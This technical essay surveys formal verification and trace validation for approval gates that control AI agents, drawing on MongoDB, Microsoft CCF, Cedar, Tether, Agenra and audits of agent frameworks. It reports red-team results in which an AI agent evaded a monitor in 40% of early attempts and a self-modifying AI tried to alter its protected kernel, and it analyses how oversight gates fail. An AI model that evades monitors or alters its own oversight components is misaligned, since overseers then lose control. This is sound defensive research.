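*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses model checking to compare a log with a specification. For an approval gate, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Programmers add logging calls wherever the code completes a step of the specification, for example where it stores an approval. Each call records which variables changed and, optionally, the name of the step.
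2. They run the software, and each component writes its events to its own file, with times from a shared clock.
3. A script merges the files into one sequence, sorted by time.
4. TLC explores the specification, but at each line of the log it considers only steps that agree with that line.
5. Where the log gives no value for a variable, TLC tries every value that the specification permits.

The log passes if TLC finds at least one behaviour allowed by the specification that matches the log to its last line. If there is none, TLC can't print a counterexample, so engineers look at the line where the longest match ends and work out whether the mistake is in the code, the specification or the logging.

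The fifth step means programmers don't have to log everything, but it makes the search longer. In one test by Cirstea and colleagues, twelve database servers had to agree on whether to commit a transaction, and the log had 73 lines. With complete logging, TLC explored 74 states. When the log recorded only the names of the steps, TLC explored 2.5 million states. That fell to about 27,000 when TLC followed one path at a time and stopped at the first match.

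Sparse logs can also let a faulty run pass. Suppose the gate logs approvals and deployments, but the service that handles revocations logs nothing. The forbidden run Approve, Revoke, Execute then leaves the log Approve, Execute. TLC accepts this log because it matches a permitted run in which the grant was still live.

Where the code logs a step also affects whether the log reveals an error. Suppose the code checks the approval, a revocation arrives, and the code then deploys. If the code logs Execute when it makes the deployment final, the log shows a deployment after a revocation and fails the comparison with the specification. A programmer who instead logs Execute at the approval check makes the deployment appear to come first, so the log passes and hides the error that the atomic Execute step was meant to rule out.

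With good logs, trace validation finds mistakes that are easy to make. In the same transaction protocol, a coordinator should commit only when every server has reported that it is ready. Cirstea and colleagues considered a version that kept the reports in a list and compared the list's length with the number of servers. If one server repeated its report after a delay, the coordinator could count it twice and commit too early. Trace validation reliably detected this bug. A gate that requires two approvers could have the same bug and count one person's approval twice.

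A log that passes is evidence about one run. Kuppe acknowledges in *Trace Validation* that the method is not exhaustive, but reports that about a dozen varied runs of one Microsoft system revealed two faults that could lose data. Finding rare faults takes many more runs. If a fault appears in one run in a thousand, 300 independent runs will miss it about 74% of the time. Because every log is finite, trace validation cannot refute a liveness property such as "a stop leads to a halt".

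### MongoDB's two experiments

In 2020 the database company MongoDB tried both methods, each on a different product. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, report that one failed and the other succeeded.

They tried trace validation on the company's main database server. Several servers hold copies of the data, and one of them, the leader, accepts writes. A write is committed once a majority of the servers have copied it. A 345-line TLA+ specification described how the servers learn which writes are committed. Two engineers spent ten weeks adding logging, revising the specification and writing a script to convert the logs. They had hoped to check all 423 handwritten tests of this part of the server, and the randomised ones, against every specification the company had. They checked only five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and only one of the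 handwritten tests passed. Davis later said in summary that the traces never matched the specification.

Davis blames a simplification that the engineers had made on purpose. When leadership changes hands, the old leader steps down before the new one steps up. The specification was not about elections, so it combined both changes into one step. The engineers tried to correct for the difference in their script but never succeeded. The specification also treated the current election number as a single value shared by all servers, whereas real servers receive it at different times. The specification of an oversight protocol can easily contain the same shortcut. The approval gate has one variable for the grant, but a deployed system may keep copies of the grant on several servers, and a revocation reaches those copies one after another.

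One mismatch was a real fault that the company already knew about. The code counted a newly added server towards the majority while that server was still copying the data and could lose it. Trace validation reproduced the fault four steps into the randomised test's log and could not continue past it, which left 2,683 steps unchecked. The engineers changed the test to avoid this situation.

Davis and colleagues list four responses to a mismatch: fix the code, change the specification, avoid the behaviour in tests, or edit the log so that it conforms. The team often chose to avoid the behaviour or edit the log because this took less work, although they worried that a mistake in the editing script might hide a fault in the server. A team under pressure to get a gate's logs to pass would be tempted to do the same.

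The team's limited changes to make the specification more realistic increased its states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. Engineers leave out detail to make model checking feasible, but then the specification may be too simple to compare with real logs. Logging alone took about a month of work, because the server runs many threads at once and the engineers had trouble recording all the variables at a single moment.

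The second experiment concerned software that synchronises data between mobile devices and a central server. If two people change the same list while offline, the software merges their changes by fixed rules, and every device must end up with the same list. The company had rewritten the server in another programming language, so two programs had to follow the same rules. Max Hirschhorn translated the 21 most complex rules, about 1,000 lines of code, into TLA+ in two weeks. TLC crashed on one combination of changes, and the crash revealed an infinite loop in the original code that years of use and randomised testing had missed.

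Hirschhorn then had TLC write out every behaviour for three participants who each make one change to a three-element list, and a small program turned each behaviour into a test. This produced 4,913 tests, which matches the number of possible combinations. Without the operation that caused the loop, each participant can change the list in 17 ways (3 replacements, 4 insertions, 6 moves, 3 deletions and 1 clearing), and 17³ is 4,913. A fourth participant would raise the number to 83,521.

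| Tests | Branches of the merge code covered |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 of 86 (21%) |
| About 8 million runs with randomised inputs | 79 of 86 (92%) |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 of 86 (100%) |

All the generated tests passed and found no further bugs in the merge code. This is strong evidence that the code followed the specification for lists of this size. The code always gives the same output for the same input, so each test also ruled out every other result for that input. The whole project took one engineer a month.

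The method suited this code because the merge rules form a self-contained function and Hirschhorn had copied the specification from the code almost line by line. The part of a gate that decides whether to allow a request is also a self-contained function, which takes the request, the approvals and the stop flag and returns yes or no. The parts that receive revocations and stops during a deployment are more like the database server, where it is hard to force events into a chosen order.

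Generated tests have since worked on a larger component. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes 87,143 tests of the software that stores data on each server. The tests take about 40 minutes to generate and run, but they cover only two keys and two transactions.

### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

Trace validation succeeded at Microsoft on a system much like MongoDB's. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for cloud services whose users do not want to trust the machines' operators. Its servers agree on a shared record of transactions through a protocol adapted from Raft, a published design that also inspired MongoDB's protocol. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* how they connected a specification of CCF's protocol to 63,000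 lines of existing code.

The logging took about a day. An existing test program ran all the servers under one clock and executed their steps one at a time, so the engineers avoided most of MongoDB's trouble with simultaneous events. They logged messages and changes of role and left TLC to infer much of the rest. Getting most of the logs to pass took about two engineer-months, part of which went into improving TLC. A second specification, of what the system's clients can observe, took only about one engineer-week. MongoDB had abandoned its project partly because it expected each new specification to take nearly as much work as the first. The CCF result shows that a later specification can take much less, although this one was simpler and was written with the code in mind.

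The project found six serious bugs before they affected any customer. Five could violate safety, and one could permanently stop the system from making progress. In several cases, trace validation exposed a small difference between the code and the specification, and model checking then showed why it mattered. For example, a leader records how much each of the other servers has copied. In the specification, this record stayed the same when a server rejected a message, but the code could lower it. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code. TLC then explored random runs and found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader wrongly treated transactions as committed. A test based on that sequence confirmed the fault in the code.

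Ordinary tests had triggered some of these faults without catching them. One fault let a server discard committed transactions. Existing tests triggered it, but their assertions were too weak to detect it, whereas trace validation compared every logged step with the specification. For another fault, the engineers' first repair passed all the tests and went into the product. Months later they revised the specification to match the code more closely, and TLC found that the repair could violate safety.

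Before they used trace validation, Howard and colleagues had a detailed specification and an exhaustive checker, but they spent part of their effort correcting safety violations that existed only in the specification. Meanwhile, the code contained bugs that no check of the specification could find. This strongly supports the modest view of model checking.

Trace validation is now part of CCF's continuous integration, the automatic checks that run as contributors change the code. The project merges about 16 changes a week, so a one-off comparison would soon be out of date. The programmers remove the extra logging from the version customers use, so the check covers test runs but not live operation.

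### A bug that returned within weeks

The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, shows how quickly drift can undo a successful check. Maric (2025), in *Yet more code conformance checking*, describes using TLA+ to look for errors in smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer digital money on the platform. Maric found a bug in a contract for a Bitcoin-backed token that could have let an attacker steal potentially millions. The team fixed the code, TLC found no errors in the corrected model, and Maric reviewed the model with the lead engineer.

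A couple of weeks later, someone adding a feature accidentally reintroduced a variant of the bug. Maric had finished with the model and did not see the change. A manual security review caught the bug at the last minute. The proof still held for the model, but the model no longer described the changed contract.

Maric then built an automatic check for the platform's governance contracts, which handle decisions such as whether to upgrade software or create new tokens. In test builds, the code records the state before and after each step. The check tests each recorded pair (s, s′) separately to see whether the specification allows a step from s to s′. Tests can therefore start from any convenient state, and nobody has to log what the rest of the platform did between steps.

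Checking steps one by one is weaker than checking whole runs because it assumes that every step's starting state is correct. Suppose a faulty database update marks a deployment as approved although nobody approved it. The specification allows the next recorded step, from a live grant to a finished deployment, so that step passes. If the log included the update, a check of the whole run would fail because no Approve step came before it. Maric calls the step-by-step approach "best-effort" and concedes that it is not sound. It is also slow because every recorded step needs its own run of the checker, but it is just fast enough for continuous integration. It would have a good chance of catching a change like the one that brought the bug back, if a test exercised the new feature.

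### Generated code and production logs

In *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs*, Hackett and Beschastnikh (2025) tested whether generating code from the specification prevents the drift that writing code by hand can cause. They used programs produced by PGo, a compiler that turns one source text into both a TLA+ specification and a running program. Their tool, TraceLink, automatically adds the logging and validates the traces.

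It found nine bugs. One was in the compiler, which swapped the two inputs of an operator. The designers had made the opposite mistake when they used that operator, so the errors cancelled out and the program passed its tests. Two more were in TraceLink's own logging. In the other six, the specification described the program's environment wrongly, for instance by assuming that the software for detecting crashed servers never makes a mistake. Correcting the specifications did not change the outcome of model checking, so the mismatches had not hidden a design fault in these systems. The engineers could not have known that without checking.

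Hackett and Beschastnikh also reintroduced the bugs one at a time, and validation detected them in 33% to 87% of cases, depending on the number of servers and the search method. A few passing logs are therefore weak evidence that a program conforms to its specification. Validation can never detect some faults, because the specification allows every step involved. For example, a badly chosen timeout can make a system spend nearly all its time on recovery.

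Most of these checks run on test builds, but Amazon's PObserve also works on logs from live services. According to P's documentation, PObserve reads a service's existing logs, sorts the events by time and passes them to monitors that each check one requirement. A monitor for the approval gate could raise an alarm whenever a deployment follows a revocation. But Brooker and Desai describe PObserve as checking after the event, so the monitor would report an unauthorised deployment, not prevent it. Cirstea and colleagues hope to study whether trace validation could run fast enough to block unsafe steps as they happen. Such a checker would itself be a gate, and engineers would have to verify that every effect passes through it.

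### OpenClaw's models

OpenClaw makes unusually detailed public claims about model checking for an agent product. *Formal verification (security models)* lists TLA+ models of OpenClaw's riskiest functions, including approvals and access to tools. In the models, the agent can run a command on a connected device only if the command is on a list of permitted commands and, where the owner requires approval, a person has approved it. Each approval works only once. Many of the models have a deliberately broken variant, for which TLC should find a counterexample. One variant checks a limit on pending requests and then records the new request in a separate step, the same kind of error as in the first version of the approval gate.

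The same OpenClaw page warns that the models are not the product's code and that the two may diverge. No automatic check connects them. An earlier version of the page gave instructions for downloading the models and running TLC. The current version says that the repository that held them is not publicly accessible, and gives no instructions for reproducing the results until someone confirms a new location.

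Outsiders can't repeat the checks, let alone compare the models with the current code. Most of the security advisories Santos-Grueiro collected concern OpenClaw, but they don't show that the models were wrong, because the faults may lie in code the models didn't cover. Writing the models may well have improved the design, but for someone deciding whether to trust the current version, results that outsiders can't rerun are little better than an assurance from the developers.

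### An audit of approval frameworks

Testing whether approvals work doesn't require a formal model of the product. In November 2026, Deng, Lu and colleagues, in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, ran pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the person approved or rejected an action. They looked at the resulting data, such as orders and bank balances, and ignored what the agent reported about its own work.

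They tested for two properties. Refusal safety means that no effect the person has denied occurs after the decision, even if the agent later reverses it. Bounded authorization completeness means that approved work gets done within a fixed number of steps H. Let A be the set of actions that are still approved and possible, and done(τ) the set of actions completed in a run τ of length H. The requirement is then

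∀a ∈ A: a ∈ done(τ).

Refusal safety and completeness are both safety properties in the formal sense, like the deadline for a shutdown, because a finite run can refute either one. They also correspond roughly to the two directions of testing, since refusal safety concerns whether the system does anything it should not, and completeness concerns whether it can do what it should. Neither property is enough alone. In one set of tasks, an agent that did nothing avoided all 100 denied effects but completed none of the 100 approved ones, while an agent that always acted had the opposite result.

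| What was tested | Effects after a rejection | Approved actions not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models, 100 paired tasks each | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| CrewAI, a framework for building agents | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
| Public workflows for n8n, an automation tool | 4 of 59 | none, because the comparison required approval to work |

Three of the four faulty n8n workflows requested a decision but never checked the response. They sent a message to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post whether or not the person approved. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the item's status as "Approved". Changing that word fixed it. All four would have passed an inspection that only checked for an approval step.

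Model checking a specification that said "act only if approved" would not have found these errors, because that specification is correct. A single test in which the request is rejected exposes each one. Teams that don't have the resources for trace validation can still run that test on every gate they deploy and repeat it after every change.

The CrewAI fault needs a less obvious test. It appears when an agent pauses for approval at a point where parallel branches meet or where the framework chooses the next branch. After the pause, the framework still had the person's approval on record but had lost the record that the approved step was waiting to run. When Deng and colleagues fixed this, all 672 approved actions ran. A specification with a variable for the approval but none for the framework's list of pending steps could not represent the fault.

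Another framework, Agno, failed in a way that resembles the counterexample for the original approval gate. A person approved a bank transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In four runs with each of the three models, Agno carried out the first transfer before it processed the message.

These results establish that such faults exist in published workflows and widely available frameworks, but the numbers are not failure rates for ordinary use. Deng and colleagues chose situations likely to cause trouble, and in the CrewAI tests they repeated the same 42 tasks many times. They selected n8n workflows whose approval steps they could interpret. There were only 59 of these, so the 95% interval for the share that ignore a rejection is wide, from 2.7% to 16.2%.

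Losing an approval can cause harm even though the agent does less than it was allowed to, because people also approve corrections. If an operator approves the rollback of a faulty release and the framework loses the approval, the faulty release keeps running, even though the gate allowed no forbidden action.

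## Can proofs about the code itself close the gap?

Trace validation and generated tests compare code with a specification on a limited number of runs. The alternative is to prove that the function that actually runs has the required property, so there is no separate model that could come to differ from it. Canadian engineers did something close to this for reactor shutdown software around 1990, almost entirely by hand.

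### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear plant, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In 1982 the owner, Ontario Hydro, chose to let computers decide when to shut down a reactor, a first for Canada (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994, *Case study*).

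Kelly, one of the engineers who did the verification, says in the talk *Parnas Tables* that the regulator raised objections in 1987. Programmers had already written and extensively tested 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal, but many design documents did not exist and nobody could quantify the software's reliability. The regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey describe his approach, a systematic way to compare a program's behaviour with its engineering specifications.

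One team turned the requirements into tables that gave the correct result for each combination of conditions. A second team derived similar tables from the code, and a third tried to prove the two sets equivalent. For the approval gate's Execute step, both tables would give "deploy" for a live grant with no stop, and "refuse" for everything else. At Darlington, a 433-line file with only 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 binders. Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

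Kelly puts the cost at $18 million in one part of the talk and at more than $30 million in another. Ontario Hydro agreed to pay because interest on the plant was about $1.8 million a day, so a ten-day delay would also have cost about $18 million.

The regulator let the plant start but, according to Lawford's *Qualification of PVS for Systematic Design Verification* (2015), accepted the software only as safe to operate, not as maintainable, and licensed it for a fixed number of years on condition that the owner redesign it. Lawford and Wassyng describe how engineers built tools for the later process that turned the tables into theorems for PVS, a program that helps people construct and check proofs.

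Kelly thinks the original exercise did not increase safety. The teams examined the application code in great detail but left out the operating-system kernel, the compiler and the timing, so a shutdown program could match its tables exactly and still respond too late.

### Bounded checking with Kani

Kani, an open-source tool from AWS, automates proofs about programs written in Rust, a language common in security-critical software. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, explain that a developer writes a proof harness, which resembles a test but leaves the inputs open. Suppose a gate has a function called decide, which takes the grant and the stop flag and returns true if the deployment may go ahead. The harness would let both inputs take any value and assert

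decide(grant, stop) ⇒ (grant = live ∧ stop = false).

Kani translates the function into a logical formula. It replaces each loop with k copies of the loop's body, followed by an assertion that the loop has finished. If Pₖ is the resulting program and φ₁, …, φₙ are all its assertions, the formula is

ψₖ = Steps(Pₖ) ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬φₙ),

where Steps(Pₖ) describes what the program computes. A solver then looks for values that make ψₖ true. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If none exist, every assertion holds for every input that the harness allows. The assertions include the ones about loops, so a passing check also proves that k was large enough. A TLC check limited to three requests gives no such assurance about a fourth.

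Even when a bound covers every repetition of a loop, the check can take too long to be practical. Firecracker, the AWS software that runs customers' programs in small virtual machines, contains a function for the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, but Kani had not finished the check after an hour. Delmas and colleagues then supplied a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every repetition, and the check took 0.54 seconds. But the solver could not derive from the invariant that the result divides both numbers, so they verified only that the result is greater than zero. People who rely on a verified function therefore need to know which property was verified.

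Firecracker also resembles an agent's gate, because it must handle whatever requests a customer's program sends. The Kani team (2022) proved that a property of the code that reads requests to a virtual disk holds even for invalid and malicious requests. Their harness leaves the request open, which serves the same purpose as leaving the agent's choices open in a TLA+ specification.

The two methods detect different faults. Kani analyses the real code, including details such as integer overflow that a design specification usually omits, but it checks one harness at a time, not the whole program. It could prove that `decide` always refuses when the stop flag is set, but that proof would not cover a stop that arrives after `decide` has returned. Model checking the whole protocol covers that case, as it did for the first version of the approval gate.

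Proofs about code also have assumptions. Delmas and colleagues warn that if a harness assumes something impossible, every assertion passes because no inputs are left to check. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) adds that the results depend on both Kani's translation and the solvers being correct. The big advantage over Darlington's binders is that developers can repeat the proofs with little effort. Firecracker's proofs run on every code change, and the project to verify Rust's standard library checks more than 16,000 harnesses each time.

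### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) use both a model and Kani to verify parts of their kernel, a separate program that authorises an AI agent's important actions. The kernel is meant to fail closed, so an action must not go ahead if the kernel is unreachable or its answer is invalid.

For the model, they used Z3, a widely used SMT solver, to prove that every state σ satisfies

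(gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ)) ⇒ (allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ)).

A gate with the fail-closed setting lets a request through only if the decision was to allow it and no communication error occurred. Z3 proved that no state breaks this rule.

The theorem would be trivially true if the gate in the model never let anything through. To show that it is not trivial, Dobrin and Chmiel used Z3 to confirm that the model can also reach a fail-open setting. This shows that the fail-closed condition excludes something, but to rule out triviality, Z3 would have to find a state in which a fail-closed gate lets a request through. Dobrin and Chmiel also mention non-triviality checks for individual gates, which may cover this.

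#### Twelve inputs

The Kani proofs cover a Rust function named gate_decision. It belongs to a circuit breaker, a component in the client software that stops calling the kernel after repeated failures. The breaker is "closed" in normal operation, "open" after failures, and "half-open" while it tests whether the kernel has recovered. The function receives this state and two yes-or-no values: whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial call is already under way. Kani proved four properties:

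- an open breaker refuses calls during the waiting period;
- an open breaker permits a call only after the waiting period;
- a half-open breaker refuses a second trial call while one is under way;
- over all inputs, the function permits a call only if the breaker is closed, half-open with no trial under way, or open after the waiting period.

The function has only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible inputs. The developers also wrote an ordinary test that tries all of them, so the test is about as strong as the proof.

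The function gate_decision decides whether the client may attempt a call to the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel call it "the production Rust decision function", which a reader could easily take to mean the function that authorises an agent's actions. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they tested, but did not prove, the code that evaluates policies and verifies signatures.

The proofs also take the function's inputs as given. Surrounding code computes the two yes-or-no values from a clock and a lock, and the breaker's state depends on how earlier network calls turned out. Kani did not check the locking, and without correct locking, two threads could both find that no trial call is under way and both get permission, the same kind of timing error as in the approval gate. Dobrin and Chmiel list as an open question whether the breaker's information about the kernel stays accurate when the system is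 overloaded.

#### From Python to Rust

The developers first wrote the kernel in Python. Before switching to the Rust version, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both. All 1,000 answers matched byte for byte, excluding four fields such as the time of issue. After the switch, a daily check began sending 570 requests over the network to the live Rust kernel and the Python program that still handles some of its policies. The first run found nine divergences, which an earlier check on samples of the requests had missed. They included differences in how the kernel handled malformed requests, in the order of its checks and in its decisions. The developers sorted the divergences into categories. Some of these were faults in the Rust code and one was outdated test expectations, but Dobrin and Chmiel do not say how many divergences were in each.

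A program generated the 1,000 requests, and the developers fixed the clock and other changing values for the comparison, so the result gave little information about the live system. If the requests had been a random sample of live traffic, a mismatch rate above 0.3% would have been unlikely. The Kani proofs could not have revealed the divergences either, because the divergences arose in how the kernel handles requests, not in the circuit breaker.

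In an adversarial test on a replica of the production system, the kernel blocked every attempt by a self-modifying AI system to change its protected components, but the test covered only the kinds of attack its designers chose.

### Cedar's two versions

Amazon took a different approach with Cedar, its language for access policies. A Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

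*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the team did not prove the production code correct. They could have written the whole engine in Lean and deployed the C code that Lean's compiler generates, but few programmers know Lean, and faults in generated code are hard to trace. Tools for proving Rust code directly could not yet handle much of the standard library. That limitation has since eased, as the work on the standard library shows.

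The team instead wrote a short reference version in Lean and a separate production version in Rust. (Brooker and Desai report that an earlier reference version used Dafny, another language for verified programs.) The Lean version has 1,673 lines, plus 5,714 lines of proofs, and the Rust version has 15,693. The proofs establish, for example, that an applicable "forbid" policy always prevails and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result. Every day, test programs generate millions of policies and requests and check whether both versions give the same answer.

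| Step | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing the Lean version and proving its properties | 4 |
| Random comparison of the Lean and Rust versions | 10 |
| Random tests of the Rust version alone | 11 |

All four bugs in the first row were in the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. One made the validator run forever on inputs so rare that the random tests had not produced them. The comparison also found mistakes in the reference version. For instance, the Lean code rejected a valid form of network address that the Rust code accepted.

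Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was an error in how the Rust engine implemented the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. A gate that lets only members of the release team approve deployments would depend on that operator. A proof about the Lean version could not prevent this bug, because it was only in the Rust code.

Amazon now recommends Cedar for gating agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, take medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and need a person's explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Teams write the tiers as Cedar policies in a product called AgentCore Policy, which enforces them at a gateway before the agent can act. If no reviewer is available,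 the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

Cedar's proofs cover how the engine applies a policy, not whether a team has put an action in the right tier. Mistakes like that are common when language models write the policies. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model's policies were equivalent to the intended ones in 66% of 200 test cases. Feedback from Cedar's analysis tools raised this to 89%.

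### Running the proved code

In Tether and Agenra, two systems from 2026, the Lean code that the developers reasoned about also checks the agent's actions, so there is no need to compare two versions. But that code relies on other software for information about what the agent is doing.

*Tether* is for agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's calls to the operating system, and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". The Lean monitor keeps a label for every file. If the agent copies a sensitive file into a public report, the report becomes sensitive, so the monitor blocks the agent from uploading it, even though it allowed the same upload before the copy. Tether applies a command's changes to the real files only if the monitor permits all of the command's actions.

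Tether's developers proved that seven invariants of their policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. But the proofs apply to abstract actions, and the step that translates system calls into those actions is unproved. When the developers told an AI agent to evade the monitor, it succeeded in 40% of its early attempts because the translation missed some file operations. After two rounds of repairs, the agent no longer succeeded.

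On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the comparison and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode's instructions included Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the attacks. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only attacks whose every action Tether can trace, which excludes those that work through databases or background processes. The developers also refined Tether's policy by running it on benchmark data, which gave it a further advantage.

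*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) covers agents that call a fixed set of tools under permissions that can run out, such as permission to send Alice the public part of a report once. The Lean core checks each call and uses up the permission before Python code invokes the tool. If the tool fails, the permission stays used up, so a retry cannot send the report twice. When a call needs a person's approval, the approval covers that exact call and works only once.

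Shivakumar and colleagues also prove results about changes to permissions, which can have surprising effects. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. Someone widens the first permission to cover either file. The core uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the first one, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A twice. If Adm(P) is the set of call sequences that the permissions P admit, a change from P to P′ preserves existing work when

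Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

Of 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, their checker certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. A change that meets the condition can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second message.

| | Tether | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | run arbitrary commands | call registered tools |
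| What the developers proved | seven invariants of one policy, and general rules for combining policies | limits on permissions, single use of approvals, and preservation of existing work under certain changes |
| What they trust without proof | the operating system, the recording of system calls, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's compiler | the Python code that translates policies and invokes tools, the tools' declared effects, and Lean's compiler |

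Agenra's proofs also assume that the core handles one call at a time. A lock in the Python code enforces this, much as a lock could make the approval gate's Execute step atomic. But the Python code is not isolated from other Python code in the same process, so an agent that can run its own code there could undermine the guarantee. Tether's monitor, by contrast, runs outside the sandbox where the agent's commands run.

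A verified core can still do worse than an unverified guard if its policy is incomplete. Agenra's original policy for the report task required the message to be public, but did not require its text to come from the report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their experiments under that policy, the verified core admitted five calls that a simple, handwritten guard with no proofs had refused.

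## Do the assumptions about the environment hold in deployment?

Even a gate whose code provably follows its specification can let through an action that nobody authorised, if something around the gate differs from what its designers assumed. The software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson expressed this dependence as a formula in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997):

D, S ⊢ R.

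R is the requirement, S is the specification, and D is domain knowledge, the facts about the environment that the system relies on. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S together. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on the paper, distinguishes them by grammatical mood. D is in the indicative because it describes how the environment is, regardless of what the new system does. R and S are in the optative because they describe how people want things to be. Programmers can make S true by writing correct code, but they can mostly only find out whether D is true.

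*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrates the formula with a city that charges a dollar to enter a park and wants nobody to enter without paying. The city installs a turnstile that is unlocked when more coins have been inserted than turns made, and locked otherwise. The turnstile alone doesn't guarantee the requirement, because people could climb in elsewhere. D therefore includes a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, which gives the park complete mediation by forcing everyone through the turnstile. D also includes a power supply that never fails and a coin box that never fills up.

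In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) wanted a specification to contain enough for programmers to build the system without knowing anything more about its environment. Programmers can therefore implement a gate perfectly without having heard of the assumptions it depends on, so someone else has to check that those assumptions hold in deployment.

### Writing out a gate's assumptions

Zave insists that requirements concern only the environment. The approval gate's requirement is about people and a live service: a new version goes live only if someone entitled to approve it has done so and has not withdrawn the approval, and no operator has ordered a stop. The specification contains only the variables grant, progress and stop and the steps that change them. Five assumptions connect the specification to the requirement.

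- **Complete mediation:** every deployment is an Execute step of this gate.
- **Protected credentials:** only the gate can use the credentials that the live service accepts.
- **Honest approval records:** grant is live only while an entitled person's approval of this version is in force, and stop is true whenever an operator has ordered a stop.
- **Correct configuration:** the gate runs with the rules that the team checked, and the names in those rules refer to the right systems.
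- **Working clocks:** if approvals expire, the gate's clock agrees closely with the approval service's clock.

With these assumptions, the argument for the requirement is a chain:

deployed ⇒ Execute ⇒ (grant = live ∧ stop = false) ⇒ (approval in force ∧ no stop ordered).

The model checker tests only the middle arrow. The left arrow is complete mediation, which in practice depends on the credentials and the configuration. The right arrow depends on the records and the clocks. If the gate's clock runs slow, an expired approval can still authorise a deployment, even though TLC's result remains correct. Santos-Grueiro's proof of commit-time authorization relies on similar assumptions.

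Godfrey and colleagues advise designers to decide, for each assumption in D, whether the system should detect its failure, given how likely the failure is and how serious it would be. In their example, a traffic light that never shows green in both directions prevents collisions only if drivers obey it and their cars work. Steel walls that rose from the road on red would make the drivers' obedience unnecessary, but the walls would need power and working machinery. Similarly, a team can have the live service check each approval itself, so that a stolen credential is no longer enough to deploy, but the requirement then depends on that service's code and settings. Such changes are worthwhile when the new assumption is easier to check than the old one.

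### Bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on how often such assumptions fail in verified software comes from distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs about their implementations, not just their designs. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

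| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed protocols | 0 | none, after more than eight months of searching |
| Specifications | 2 | no requirement that a repeated request take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool that reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | a server that lost data if it crashed while saving |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its eleven bugs could make servers crash or hang, and some of the eleven also caused wrong results or lost data.

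Chapar's bugs fit Zave and Jackson's formula. Its proof assumed a network that delivers messages reliably, but the servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A single duplicated message could let an old value overwrite a newer one. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold. They were right about the proof, but the assumption about the network, D in the formula, was false. They suggested several repairs. Some would make the assumption true, for example by having servers acknowledge messages, and others would include the network's faults in the model.

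A gate could easily have bugs like Verdi's. After a crash, a Verdi server tried to open the file containing its saved state. If a temporary error prevented this, the server treated the file as missing and answered requests as if the earlier operations had never happened. A gate that recovered in the same way might lose every revocation saved in the file. Verdi's server also failed to separate commands from their contents properly, so a client could send what looked like one command and make the server run several. If a gate had this fault, a person approving an action might unknowingly release another one with it.

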